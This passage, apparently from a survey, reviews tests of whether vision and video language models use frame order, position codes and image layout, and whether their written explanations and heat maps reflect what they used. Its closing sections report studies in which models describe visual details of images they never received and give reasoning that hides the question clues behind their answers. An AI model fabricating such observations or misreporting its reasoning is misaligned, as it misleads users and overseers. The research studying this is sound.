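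Accuracy against the original answers can still miss changes in how a model responds to reversed frames. On TOMATO with reversed frames, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy barely changed, from 22.3% before the *ORDO* training to 24.5% afterwards. But for 457 of the questions, reversal implies a specific new answer, such as "decelerating" instead of "accelerating". One model gave that new answer 19.9% of the time before training and 54.5% afterwards, and another went from 25.8% to 47.3%. After training, both models followed the reversed motion in about half of these cases.

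Reversal is informative only when it should change the answer. Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, ran a model called LLaVA-OV-7B on eight benchmarks and found that shuffling or reversing the frames often made little or no difference. To find more useful questions, they compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer options for the forward video, p, and for the reversed video, p̃:

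divergence = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p̃ᵢ).

If the probabilities of two options move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23, even though the model still prefers the first option. The divergence therefore detects changes that a count of changed answers would miss. A high value is evidence that the model is sensitive to the altered frames, but it doesn't show whether the model followed the reversed events or only became less certain.

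### When pictures and position codes disagree

An ordinary reversal shows whether frame order affects the answer, but not how the model obtains that order. The model might use the sequence in which the frames arrive or the position codes attached to them. Rahman separated these two sources by making them conflict. The table shows the procedure for a four-frame video.

| Input | Pictures, in order of arrival | Position codes |
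| --- | --- | --- |
| Original video | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Backwards video | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Conflict | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

In the backwards video, each frame gets a new code for its new position, so the order of the pictures and their codes both indicate that the events ran backwards. In the conflict condition, each frame keeps its original code, so the pictures arrive in backwards order but their codes still indicate the forward order.

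Rahman then scored every answer twice, once against the correct answer for the forward video and once against that for the reversed video. One set of 232 TVBench questions asks which way an object moves and offers four options, so guessing would match each correct answer 25% of the time.

| Input | Qwen3-VL 4B, forward answer | Qwen3-VL 4B, reversed answer | Molmo2 4B, forward answer | Molmo2 4B, reversed answer |
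| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original video | 47% | – | 70% | – |
| Backwards video | 6% | 63% | 3% | 65% |
| Conflict | 6% | 61% | 62% | 5% |

The backwards video is the control. Both models gave the reversed answer about two thirds of the time, so both can follow backwards motion when the pictures and position codes agree. When the two conflicted, Qwen3-VL gave almost the same answers as before, so it relied mainly on the sequence of pictures. Molmo2 switched from the reversed answer to the forward one, although only the position codes had changed. Larger versions of both models gave similar results.

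The answers had to be scored against the reversed event as well as the forward one, because the forward score alone would have been misleading. Qwen3-VL's forward accuracy dropped from 47% to 6%, but 61% of its answers matched the reversed event, whereas confusion from the conflict should have spread them over the four options. Molmo2 depends on order and obtains it from the codes, although its forward accuracy dropped only from 70% to 62%, which alone would suggest that order had little effect on its answers.

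Molmo2's result follows largely from its design. Each image token can draw on those before and after it, so almost nothing except the codes marks one frame as earlier than another. If every frame keeps its original code, Molmo2 receives nearly the same input whatever order the frames arrive in. It still needs the pictures to see what moved and uses the codes to put them in order, so the result doesn't mean that it ignores the pictures.

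The evidence for Qwen3-VL is less consistent. From the TempCompass questions about changing attributes, Rahman selected those that a model answered correctly from the full video but not from one frame. In the conflict, the 4B version gave the forward and reversed answers about equally often, with an interval for the difference from −21 to 23 points. The 8B version favoured the reversed answer by 24 points, with an interval from 1 to 45. The 4B and 8B versions of Molmo2 chose the forward answer almost every time. For the 4B Qwen3-VL, the conclusion depends on the TVBench results.

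Qwen3-VL 8B's results also show that a model can follow direction without following the whole event. It was right on 79% of the reversed videos of moving objects but only 38% of the originals. In many of the originals, an object enters quickly and then slows down, so most of the movement comes early. When at least 70% of the movement was in the first half, the model was right on only 9% of the originals, though there were just 11 of these. When less than half of the movement was in the first half, it was right on 46%. Rahman infers that the model judged direction from the last frames, where reversal put more of the movement. An explanation that "the ball slows down as it moves up the screen" would suggest that the model had followed the whole movement, which it probably hadn't.

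The conflict test requires control over a model's position codes, so outsiders can run it only on open models, but anyone who can submit a video can run an ordinary reversal with two labels. Rahman used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger models may rely on the two sources differently.

### Why another study found position codes unimportant

Shi, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Matters*, had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that position codes contribute little to a model's understanding of time in video. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on TempCompass and measured the probability it gave to the correct answer. When they reversed the codes and left the frames alone, the probability fell by only 1.1% to 1.8%, depending on the type of question. When they reversed the frames and kept each frame's original code, the same conflict that Rahman later used,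 it fell by as much as 15.5%.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. In Qwen2.5-VL, each token can draw only on earlier ones, which gives the model information about order even without codes. Qwen3-VL has the same design, and reversing only its codes lowered its TempCompass score by 5 to 6 points, a modest drop that fits the earlier finding. Molmo2's image tokens are not restricted in this way. Shuffling only its codes lowered the 4B version's score from 72.8% to 55.3%, almost as much as shuffling the frames did (54.5%).

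The direction of attention isn't the whole explanation. PerceptionLM, the third family that Rahman tested, also lets each token draw only on earlier ones. Yet in the conflict, its smallest version gave the forward answer to 72% of the questions about attributes and the reversed answer to 19%. The three families differ in their training and in the form of their codes, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

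The two studies also scored the conflict differently. Shi and colleagues tracked only the probability of the original answer. A fall in that probability could mean that the model followed the reversed frames or that the mismatch confused it. A model like Molmo2 would have shown almost no fall, and a tester could have wrongly concluded that it ignores frame order. The result from Shi and colleagues is good evidence that the models they tested don't depend much on video position codes, but it doesn't extend to video models in general.

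### The bias towards forward time

Models tend to describe events in the direction they usually happen, even when the video shows the opposite. TempCompass includes 95 clips that are reversed copies of other clips in the set. Rahman showed these to seven models as ordinary videos, with pictures and codes in agreement. Accuracy was 19 to 33 points lower than on the originals. Qwen3-VL 4B's accuracy, for example, fell from 80% to 47%.

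In six of the seven models, 59% to 75% of the errors matched the correct answer for the original clip, compared with about 37% if the models had picked among the wrong options by chance. One clip, a construction video played backwards, looks like a demolition, but models answered that the building was "being constructed". The errors of the weakest model, PerceptionLM 1B, matched the original clip's answer no more often than chance would predict.

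This bias can't explain the difference between Qwen3-VL and Molmo2, because it was about equally strong in both families. It led to forward answers on roughly 30% of the reversed clips, whereas Molmo2 4B gave the forward answer to 97% of the attribute questions in the conflict test. The bias still affects ordinary reversal tests. A model may keep its original answer because buildings usually go up, just as it may answer "the thief" because guards usually arrest thieves. It may have detected the backwards motion and still given the answer that fits the familiar event.

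Xue and colleagues tested more directly whether models detect which way time runs, by asking them whether each of 613 videos was playing forwards or backwards. Most of the open models they tested gave the same reply every time and scored about 50%. GPT-4o scored 52.8% on one set of videos and 54.0% on another, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current ones.

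In the second task, models saw a video and chose between a caption for the forward version and one for the reversed version. GPT-4o chose correctly 69.5% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 66.6%, although Qwen had scored no better than guessing when asked to name the direction of playback. So a model can respond to the direction of an event even if it cannot report whether a video is running backwards. A tester checking an explanation about an event should ask about the event rather than the direction of playback.

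Xue and colleagues then trained models by rewarding them both for responding differently to a video and its reversal and for matching a reference answer. This raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score on the caption task from 62.3% to 68.8%. After such training, a changed response to a reversed video is weak evidence of understanding, because the training rewarded the change itself. Checking whether the new response correctly describes the reversed event is still a useful test.

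### Testing a written explanation

Suppose a clip begins with a man drinking from a cup, and a tester asks a model what he did with the cup. The model answers that he put it down and explains that "the cup was put down after he drank". This explanation refers to the order of two events and the direction of a movement.

If the tester shuffles the frames and the answer stays the same, the model didn't need their order to reach it. In a clip of a man drinking from a cup, for example, some frames show the cup at his mouth and others show it on the table. The model could guess that he drank first, because people usually put a cup down after drinking. If the cup is transparent, the level of the drink also hints at the order. The model may still have used the frame order in the original clip, so an unchanged answer is only weak evidence against the explanation.

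Played backwards, the clip shows the man picking up a cup from the table and drinking. Picking up a cup is as ordinary as putting one down, so the bias towards forward time should have little influence. Rahman recommends such time-symmetric events for this reason. A shattering glass would be a poor choice, because a model could reject the backwards version as impossible. The tester can offer the model four answers and write down beforehand what choosing each one would suggest.

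| Answer to the reversed clip | What it would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| He picked it up before he drank | The answer follows the direction of the clip |
| He put it down after he drank | The answer comes from the content or from habit |
| He handed it to someone | The reversal confused the model |
| He knocked it over | The reversal confused the model |

The second answer would count against the explanation, because nobody puts the cup down in the reversed clip. The tester should use many clips, and half of the originals should show someone picking up a cup, so that a model with a fixed preference for "put it down" doesn't look sensitive to direction.

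The first answer would support the explanation's claim about the cup's movement, but not necessarily the words "after he drank". A model that judges direction from the last few frames, as Qwen3-VL 8B seems to, could detect the cup going down without using evidence of whether the man had drunk from it. A clip in which he puts the cup down and then drinks from a bottle would help separate these possibilities. If the model still writes that he put the cup down after he drank, it is probably adding the usual sequence of events.

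It matters less whether the model got the order from the pictures or from their position codes. In an ordinary video the two agree, and "After he drank" can be a faithful description in either case. The difference matters if software assigns the wrong codes, because a model like Molmo2 could then confidently describe events in the wrong order.

Most of the evidence on reversal comes from multiple-choice answers, but Xue and colleagues also give one example of free description. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described both a clip and its reversal as "unwrapping". They suggest that the model may have favoured the more common word. They chose the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such descriptions occur. For that clip, though, even a correct use of "unwrapping" was not evidence that the model had followed the direction of the movement.

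## Shuffling image patches

A still picture also has structure, which is the arrangement of its parts. Researchers destroy this structure by cutting the picture into square patches and rearranging them. This keeps every pixel but breaks outlines and changes where objects are. It helps test claims that a model recognises objects by their shape, or that it can tell where one object is relative to another.

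Experiments on the second claim had different results. In one, a model gave nearly the same answers after researchers shuffled all its image tokens. In others, scrambling position information ruined models' answers about left and right. The experiments intervened at different points in the model, and the first probably left most of the position information in place.

### Three ways to scramble a picture

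A typical vision-language model has an image encoder, which turns patches into tokens, and a language model, which receives those tokens together with the question. Shuffling the patches before the encoder changes the picture itself. Each patch keeps the same pixels but has new neighbours and gets the position code of its new location.

Shuffling the encoder's output tokens is a weaker intervention, because the encoder has already processed the intact picture and its tokens may still contain information about where each patch was.

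A little algebra makes the difference exact. Let X be the patches, C the position codes for the places in the grid, E(X, C) the encoder's output and P a reshuffling. Because attention itself ignores order, reordering the patches together with their codes only reorders the output. It follows that

shuffling before the encoder: E(PX, C) = P · E(X, P⁻¹C)

shuffling after the encoder: P · E(X, C).

Both give the language model its tokens in a new order, but only the first also pairs the patches with the wrong codes, written P⁻¹C. (The first equation holds when the pieces are the encoder's own patches. It is only approximate for encoders that merge neighbouring patches or restrict attention to small windows.)

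The remaining option is to change only the position information. A tester can scramble the position codes inside the encoder, or replace a token with one from a picture where the same object is in a different place.

| Operation | What it leaves intact | What it destroys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffle patches before the encoder | the inside of each patch | outlines that cross patches, and each patch's place |
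| Shuffle the encoder's output tokens | whatever the encoder computed, often including place | the order in which the language model receives the tokens |
| Scramble or replace position information | the pixels or the object's identity, and the order of the tokens | the link between an object and its place |

How a token gets information about its position depends on the encoder. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) points out that some encoders add to each patch a learned code for its position, so even a picture of a single colour produces different tokens in different places. Qwen2.5-VL uses only rotary codes, which affect how much information each patch takes from the others, so a single-colour picture produces identical tokens. In an ordinary picture the patches differ, so the information a token has taken from other patches can still reveal its position.

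### Patch size and the texture debate

The size of the patches determines how much structure shuffling destroys. Shuffling single pixels preserves only the colours, while a few large patches may each contain a whole face. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut pictures 224 pixels wide into grids of 3×3 or 6×6. They treat the 3×3 shuffle as removing global shape (the outline of the whole object) and the 6×6 shuffle as also removing local shape (the form of its parts). The 6×6 shuffle left their measures of texture unchanged and reduced their measure of shape to 18% of its original value.

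There is an older dispute about whether image classifiers rely on local features or overall shape. In 2019, Brendel and Bethge reported that classifiers built on bags of local image features did surprisingly well on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The same year, Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an airplane with the texture of a clock. Convolutional networks, then the usual kind of image classifier, tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to go by shape. In 2021, Naseer and colleagues found that vision transformers were also largely insensitive to the arrangement of image patches.

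Burgert and colleagues object to how Geirhos and colleagues set up the conflict. The "texture" also contained colours and bits of outline, and it covered the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. A model may also prefer one cue in a conflict without depending on it in ordinary pictures. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and tested 20 people and 12 models on the same pictures. The table shows how much of their original accuracy some of them kept.

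| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet50 (convolutional), basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP ViT (transformer trained on pictures and captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% |

A classifier that used only texture should do well on shuffled patches and badly on smoothed pictures. The basic ResNet50 did much worse on the 6×6 shuffle than on the smoothed pictures. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

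The result is evidence against a purely texture-based account, but I wouldn't read the 28% as a measure of reliance on local shape. People kept 76% of their accuracy, so the patches still held enough information to name most of the objects. The same architecture with better training kept 62%. Part of the older network's loss could come from the unfamiliar block edges that shuffling creates, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge such artifacts. They also note that some modern training methods resemble patch shuffling, which may have prepared the newer networks for the test. The shuffling and smoothing also weren't equally strong, since smoothing of about the strength they used left half of the measured texture in place.

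Networks also rely on different features depending on the images they were trained on. Those trained on satellite and aerial pictures lost less performance from patch shuffling than those trained on everyday photographs, but more from smoothing. This makes sense if a field or a residential area looks much the same however its parts are arranged.

### Presence questions on shuffled pictures

In *SDCD*, Xia, Wang and Li (2026) measured how well vision encoders recognize and retrieve pictures whose patches have been shuffled. A vision transformer kept substantial accuracy on 500 ImageNet pictures across a wide range of patch sizes, and CLIP could still match many shuffled pictures to their captions. They conclude that these encoders have largely become visual bags of words.

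Their next experiment fits that description less well. They asked a vision-language model "Is there a … in the image?" about objects in 1,000 pictures, before and after shuffling. When the object was present, shuffling sharply lowered the model's score for "yes", bringing it close to the score for "no". When the object was absent, the score for "yes" rose and on average exceeded the score for "no". Shuffling would have changed neither answer much if the model had only collected evidence from separate patches.

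Xia and colleagues attribute the false "yes" to texture. Once a pillow's outline is gone, they argue, its cat-like fur may suggest a cat. That may be right for some pictures, but a simple loss of evidence could also explain the scores. The scores for "yes" and "no" moved closer together for objects in the picture and crossed for absent ones, so the model had become bad at telling present objects from absent ones. A matched control would help separate the two explanations.

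They use the effect to correct the model's answers to intact pictures, by subtracting a multiple of its scores for the shuffled copy. The results give indirect evidence about how the degree of shuffling matters. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, answered 85.9% of one set of presence questions correctly when the pieces were 14 pixels wide, 83.8% when they were 28 pixels wide, and 82.8% when they were 56 pixels wide. Larger pieces preserve more of the picture, so the shuffled copy contrasts less with the original.

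The 14-pixel pieces are the same size as the patches in LLaVA-1.5's encoder. Xia and colleagues used 28-pixel pieces for Qwen2.5-VL, which merges neighbouring patches. Shuffling smaller pieces would change what is inside each token, much as shuffling parts of words makes the words unreadable.

### Shuffling the encoder's output

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, let LLaVA-1.5's encoder process intact pictures and then put its output tokens in random order.

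| Benchmark | Original order | Random order | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 78.2% | 77.35% | −0.85 |
| POPE (is an object present?) | 87.3% | 87.1% | −0.2 |
| GQA (questions that combine several facts) | 61.36% | 58.62% | −2.74 |
| CV-Bench 2D (counting and spatial relations) | 56.59% | 56.26% | −0.33 |

They describe the model as treating a picture as a "bag of tokens". They propose that this happens because image tokens have far larger numerical values than text tokens, which overwhelm the position codes in the language model. When they trained a version with smaller image values, its accuracy on their own spatial test rose from 56.6% to 59.3%, which modestly supports this explanation.

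The small losses don't show that the model ignores layout, because the shuffled tokens may still contain information about their original positions. The benchmarks are also a weak test. POPE's questions are only about whether objects are present, and the 2D part of CV-Bench has more questions about counting (788) than about spatial relations (650). Qi and colleagues found further evidence of this when they averaged the 576 image tokens into one and retrained the model. Accuracy on three of these benchmarks fell by at most 8.5%, though almost all spatial detail was gone. They accept that the small drop may be partly due to the benchmarks.

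They also built a test from simple coloured shapes, with questions such as "Is the circle below the square?" that knowledge of the world doesn't help answer. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) says that a later version of *Beyond Semantics* reports a sharp drop in accuracy on this test when the tokens are shuffled. So even LLaVA-1.5's language model uses the order of its image tokens for some questions, and "bag of tokens" is a better description of its behaviour on the common benchmarks than of the model in general.

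### Scrambling the position information itself

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, shuffled the position codes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, either in the encoder or in the language model, without changing the pixels.

| Codes shuffled | What'sUp (spatial) | COCO-QA (spatial) | VG Attribution (not spatial) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.7% | 87.3% | 90.8% |
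| Row and column codes in the encoder | 9.0% | 34.9% | 85.9% |
| Row and column codes in the language model | 80.8% | 76.8% | 90.6% |

Shuffling the encoder's codes destroyed most of the spatial accuracy but lowered accuracy on questions about objects' attributes by only 5 points. These non-spatial questions serve as a control, since they show that the model could still recognise what was in the picture. The 9% score needs some caution, though, because What'sUp offers four options (left, right, on and under), so a model that had only lost the layout should get about 25%. The scrambled codes must also have pushed the model towards particular wrong answers or disrupted its replies.

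Cui, Yang and colleagues gave each patch the position code of the mirrored column, so that a patch at the left edge got the code for the right edge. A model that uses these codes to tell left from right should then answer as if the picture were flipped. On 383 left–right questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer matched its answer to the flipped picture 93.2% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the codes were unchanged. After mirroring, the figures were 89.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 84.3% for InternVL3-2B.

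They also reversed the order of the token columns entering the language model, a more orderly version of the shuffle in *Beyond Semantics*. This changed 2.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers. Reversing the order of the rows, which shouldn't affect left and right, changed 4.4%.

Because these questions have only two options, Cui, Yang and colleagues also rearranged the column codes at random, as a control for disruption. Rearrangements that reversed the two objects changed answers 19 to 31 percentage points more often than those that kept them in order, but even the latter changed 17% to 44% of answers. Both the objects' order in the codes and disruption must therefore have contributed to the effect of mirroring. The results on What'sUp, which has four options, are harder to attribute to disruption. On that test, mirroring changed "left" to "right" or the reverse for 72% to 95% of the questions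 that each model had answered correctly for both the original and the flipped picture.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, changed the encoder's output. Their pictures showed three items in a row or column, and the model had to name, for example, the colour of the square to the left of the green one. They replaced each item's tokens with tokens from a picture of that item alone in the middle, and the background tokens with tokens from an empty picture. The new tokens took the same places in the sequence but did not contain the items' original positions.

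| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% → 60% | 100% → 62% | 100% → 43% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% → 62% | 100% → 51% | 96% → 19% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% → 57% | 99% → 64% | 99% → 54% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% → 41% | 55% → 78% | 63% → 42% |

Guessing among the three items would give 33%. Most scores stayed above that, which suggests that the language models could partly recover the layout from the token sequence. The 19% score is below chance, so the replacement itself probably caused some errors.

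Pixtral is an exception, and its accuracy on shapes rose. When Cui, Prakash and colleagues copied position information between pictures, they found no usable signal in Pixtral's encoder output. Its language model seems to compute the order itself, in layers 8 to 17. This may be why Pixtral did so poorly on the intact pictures. Removing information that it barely uses would probably not lower its accuracy consistently.

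They also found where the other models store information about an item's position. They trained a simple classifier to predict that position from the item's tokens, and it also worked on the background tokens around the item, in strips across the picture. Swapping only the left and right items' tokens between two pictures didn't reliably change a model's answer. Swapping them together with the surrounding strips made the model name the item on the opposite side, as predicted. A random shuffle of the output tokens moves all these tokens without changing their contents.

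This largely resolves the apparent conflict, although the closest evidence comes from models other than LLaVA-1.5. The position information that matters most usually comes from the encoder, and shuffling the encoder's output doesn't remove it. There are exceptions even in models that follow this pattern. When Cui, Yang and colleagues split pictures into two tiles and had InternVL3-2B encode each one separately, its language model used the order of the tiles, which it needed because the encoder's codes give a patch's place only within its own tile. All these models are also small by current standards, with at most 12 billion parameters.

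### "Is there a dog?" and "Is the dog to the left of the chair?"

Suppose a photograph shows a dog to the left of a chair. A model is asked whether there is a dog and whether the dog is to the left of the chair, and it answers "yes" to both questions. It explains the first answer by saying that it can see a dog's head and legs, and the second by saying that the dog is further left than the chair. The table shows what to expect if both explanations are right.

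| Test | "Is there a dog?" | "Is the dog to the left of the chair?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffle large patches of the picture | yes | depends on where the pieces land |
| Shuffle the encoder's output tokens | yes | usually still yes |
| Remove position information from the tokens | yes | close to guessing |
| Flip the picture | yes | no |

If the answer to the first question stays the same after shuffling, that doesn't count against the explanation, which mentions parts of the dog and not their arrangement. If the model had cited the outline of the whole animal, a coarse shuffle would be a fair but weak test, because people also name nearly all objects correctly after a 3×3 shuffle. When the pieces are smaller, the tester should also ask about animals that aren't in the image, because the model may answer "yes" for those too.

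For the second question, shuffling the output tokens is a poor test. A model that relies entirely on the layout may keep its answer because the shuffled tokens still contain the layout. Shuffling the picture is not much better, since pieces of the dog may land on both sides of the chair. Flipping the picture keeps both objects whole, and a model that relies on the layout should switch to a particular new answer. This test also works on models whose internals outsiders can't access.

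The tester should also ask whether the chair is to the left of the dog, because a model that always answers "left" would be right about the original photograph. Cui, Yang and colleagues took questions that three models had got wrong and swapped the two objects. The models gave the same relation again in 64% to 93% of cases.

A model could pass both checks using only the half of the picture the dog is in, without comparing the dog's position with the chair's. To rule this out, the tester needs a photograph with both objects in the left half and the chair nearer the left edge. A model that compares their positions will answer that the dog is not to the left of the chair, while a model that uses only the dog's half will answer that it is.

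## Whether the explanation changes when the structure is gone

Most shuffling tests compare the model's answers to the intact and shuffled inputs but use only its explanation for the intact one. A tester who asks for an explanation both times can also check whether the explanation depends on the structure. If the model cites the same word order even when the words are no longer in that order, its explanation is poor evidence that it used word order.

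This test works best when the tester can check the explanation against the input. Suppose a model reads "The guard arrested the thief", answers that the thief ended up in custody, and explains that "the thief" comes after "arrested". In the shuffled words "thief the guard the arrested", nothing comes after "arrested". If the model gives the same explanation for the shuffled words, the explanation is false.

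### Four possible outcomes

| Answer after shuffling | Explanation after shuffling | What this supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes | No longer cites the original order | Both respond to the order, as they should if the first explanation was right, though confusion could have the same effect |
| Changes | Still cites the original order | Something about the shuffle affects the answer, and the explanation doesn't report it |
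| Stays the same | No longer cites the original order | The model has another route to the answer, and the first explanation may still have been accurate |
| Stays the same | Still cites the original order | The model gives this explanation with or without the order, so the explanation is weak evidence of what the model used |

The last outcome is the strongest evidence against the explanation, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored the order of the intact sentence. A model could parse intact sentences, rely on vocabulary for shuffled ones, and give the same grammatical explanation for both.

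Rates over many items are more informative than single cases. Suppose a model cites word order in 85 of 100 explanations of intact sentences and in 80 of 100 explanations of shuffled ones. It is then only about 1.06 times (85/80) as likely to cite word order when the sentence is intact, so a reader learns almost nothing from such an explanation about whether the model had a meaningful order to use. If the model cited word order in only 10 of the explanations of shuffled sentences, the ratio would be 8.5.

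### Why a model might cite an order that is gone

The model may have worked out the original order from the content. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that two versions of the video model LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks after the frames were shuffled. It suggests that the models recognise common scenarios from isolated frames and infer the rest. If a model does this with the clip of a man drinking from a cup, "he put it down after he drank" is an inference about the original event, and probably a correct one.

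Sometimes the order is still there. A light shuffle can leave the relevant phrase intact. In Rahman's conflict test, Molmo2 still received the forward order from the position codes, so an explanation that cited that order could have accurately reported what the codes indicated.

The question may also presuppose an order. When asked "What did he do after he drank?", a model may describe a sequence that it did not find in the frames. The tester can reduce this problem by telling the model that some inputs are scrambled and that "I can't tell" is an acceptable answer.

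If the model internally restored the original sentence and answered from that, its explanation can be wrong about the scrambled input but still accurately describe how the model reached its answer. The tester can ask the model to write out the sentence in its original order, but success would show only that the model can restore the order, not that it did so before answering.

In OrderProbe, Kang and colleagues' benchmark of scrambled four-character expressions, models often explained the meaning well but got the character order wrong. A sensible explanation of scrambled text therefore doesn't show that the model restored the original order.

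A stable explanation doesn't show that a model has recovered the input's structure. For Korean expressions, the models restored the order only 5.7% of the time on average, compared with 25.2% for simplified Chinese. But the quality of their explanations varied least across the different scrambled orders in Korean, with a consistency score of 0.76 out of 1, against 0.64 in simplified Chinese. Kang and colleagues attribute this consistency to the generic explanations that models give when they are unsure. The explanations in this benchmark define an expression rather than give a reason for an answer, so they are only indirect evidence about whether models use the reasons they state.

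### Sanity checks for heat maps

In an earlier paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) left the images unchanged and destroyed what the model had learned, to test whether its heat maps would change. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, one layer after another from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly reassigned labels. A heat map that stays the same in these tests can't be explaining what the original network learned.

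The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed however many layers were randomized, while those from plain gradients and GradCAM did change. The maps that barely changed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. They would convince a person because they trace the bird in the picture, even if the network had learned nothing about birds.

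Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that such a check shouldn't decide on its own which methods to keep. Their first objection is that it rewards noise. One common measure of the similarity between maps A and B includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is small. The check then registers a large change and gives the method a good score, though the maps contain no information.

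They also show that a sound method can do badly on the check, because randomising the upper layers may leave much of the model's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output whatever the upper layers are, and an accurate map will leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks have connections that carry values past the randomised layer, and in one of these the output scores before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the check, did substantially better than plain gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions each map marked as important and measured the effect on the classifier.

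A model that words its written explanations differently every time will seem to respond to shuffling, so the tester should collect two explanations of each intact input and use the difference between them as a baseline. An unchanged explanation is a fault only if the shuffle removed what the explanation cites.

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) destroyed the structure of pet photographs by shuffling their pixels, then measured the distance between the heat maps for the original and shuffled pictures. The table shows average distances for three of their classifiers.

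| Heat-map method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50, pretrained | ViT-B/16, pretrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.007 | 0.082 | 0.030 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.004 | 0.033 | 0.013 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.082 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| Feature Permutation | 0.017 | 0.028 | 0.010 |

Cedro and Chlebus conclude that most gradient-based maps changed only slightly. Such a small change would be hard to defend, because a pixel shuffle puts different pixels in each region of the picture. If a map still marked the same pixels, its marks would be scattered across the picture. But the distances between maps depend on how large the maps' values are, so a small distance may reflect small values more than a stable map. The comparison also leaves out the classifiers' answers, so it can't place any picture in one of the four outcomes.

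### Counterfactual tests of written explanations

In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues introduced a test for written explanations that changes the input's content rather than its order. The tester edits a few words, and if the answer changes, the explanation should mention those words. However, an explanation that repeats the whole input always passes. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues refined the test to measure instead whether explanations mention edits more often when the edits have a larger effect on the answer's probabilities.

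*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts both versions to pictures. The researchers used about 3,400 photographs to make some 5,300 pairs of pictures, each an original and a copy without one object, such as a backpack. They then collected answers and explanations from eight open models. They measured the effect on the answer as

shift = ½ Σ |pₖ − p′ₖ|,

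where pₖ and p′ₖ are the probabilities of answer k before and after the removal. The shift is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model moves all its probability to other answers.

The simpler test counts a failure only when removing the object changes the answer and the explanations don't mention the object. If removing the object changes 6% of the answers, a model that never mentions it still scores 94%. This is why scores on the simpler test were often close to the maximum. The correlation was more informative, because it showed that the models sometimes left out an object whose removal had a large effect and mentioned one whose removal had little effect.

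Explanations written after the answer matched the effects of removing objects more closely than reasoning written before it, so writing the reasons first doesn't guarantee a better report of which objects mattered. The researchers also ran photographs through the same editing software without removing anything. The answers shifted less, so the editing alone doesn't explain the results.

This scoring counts a mention in either explanation, so a model that cites the backpack only while it is in the picture gets the same credit as one that still cites it after it is gone. In a structure-destruction test, a tester needs to score the two explanations separately to find those that cite a lost structure.

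### Explanations that cite an absent image

Several recent studies look for reasons that refer to something the model never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions about pictures to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without supplying the pictures. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

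On six benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images. Their written reasoning typically described a picture that would lead to the chosen answer, and didn't mention the clues in the question that made this accuracy possible.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on a held-out test, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. The model can't take images, so any visual details it cites can't come from the X-ray.

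When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. The warning therefore changes the behaviour being tested. A tester who tells a model that some frames are scrambled should also run the test without saying so.

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) paired each of 1,000 questions with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. When the image was blank or wrong, ten open models answered as if it supported the question in 45% to 88% of cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest overall rate, but it still did this for 74% of blank images, 38% of wrong images from the same field and 24% of those from another field.

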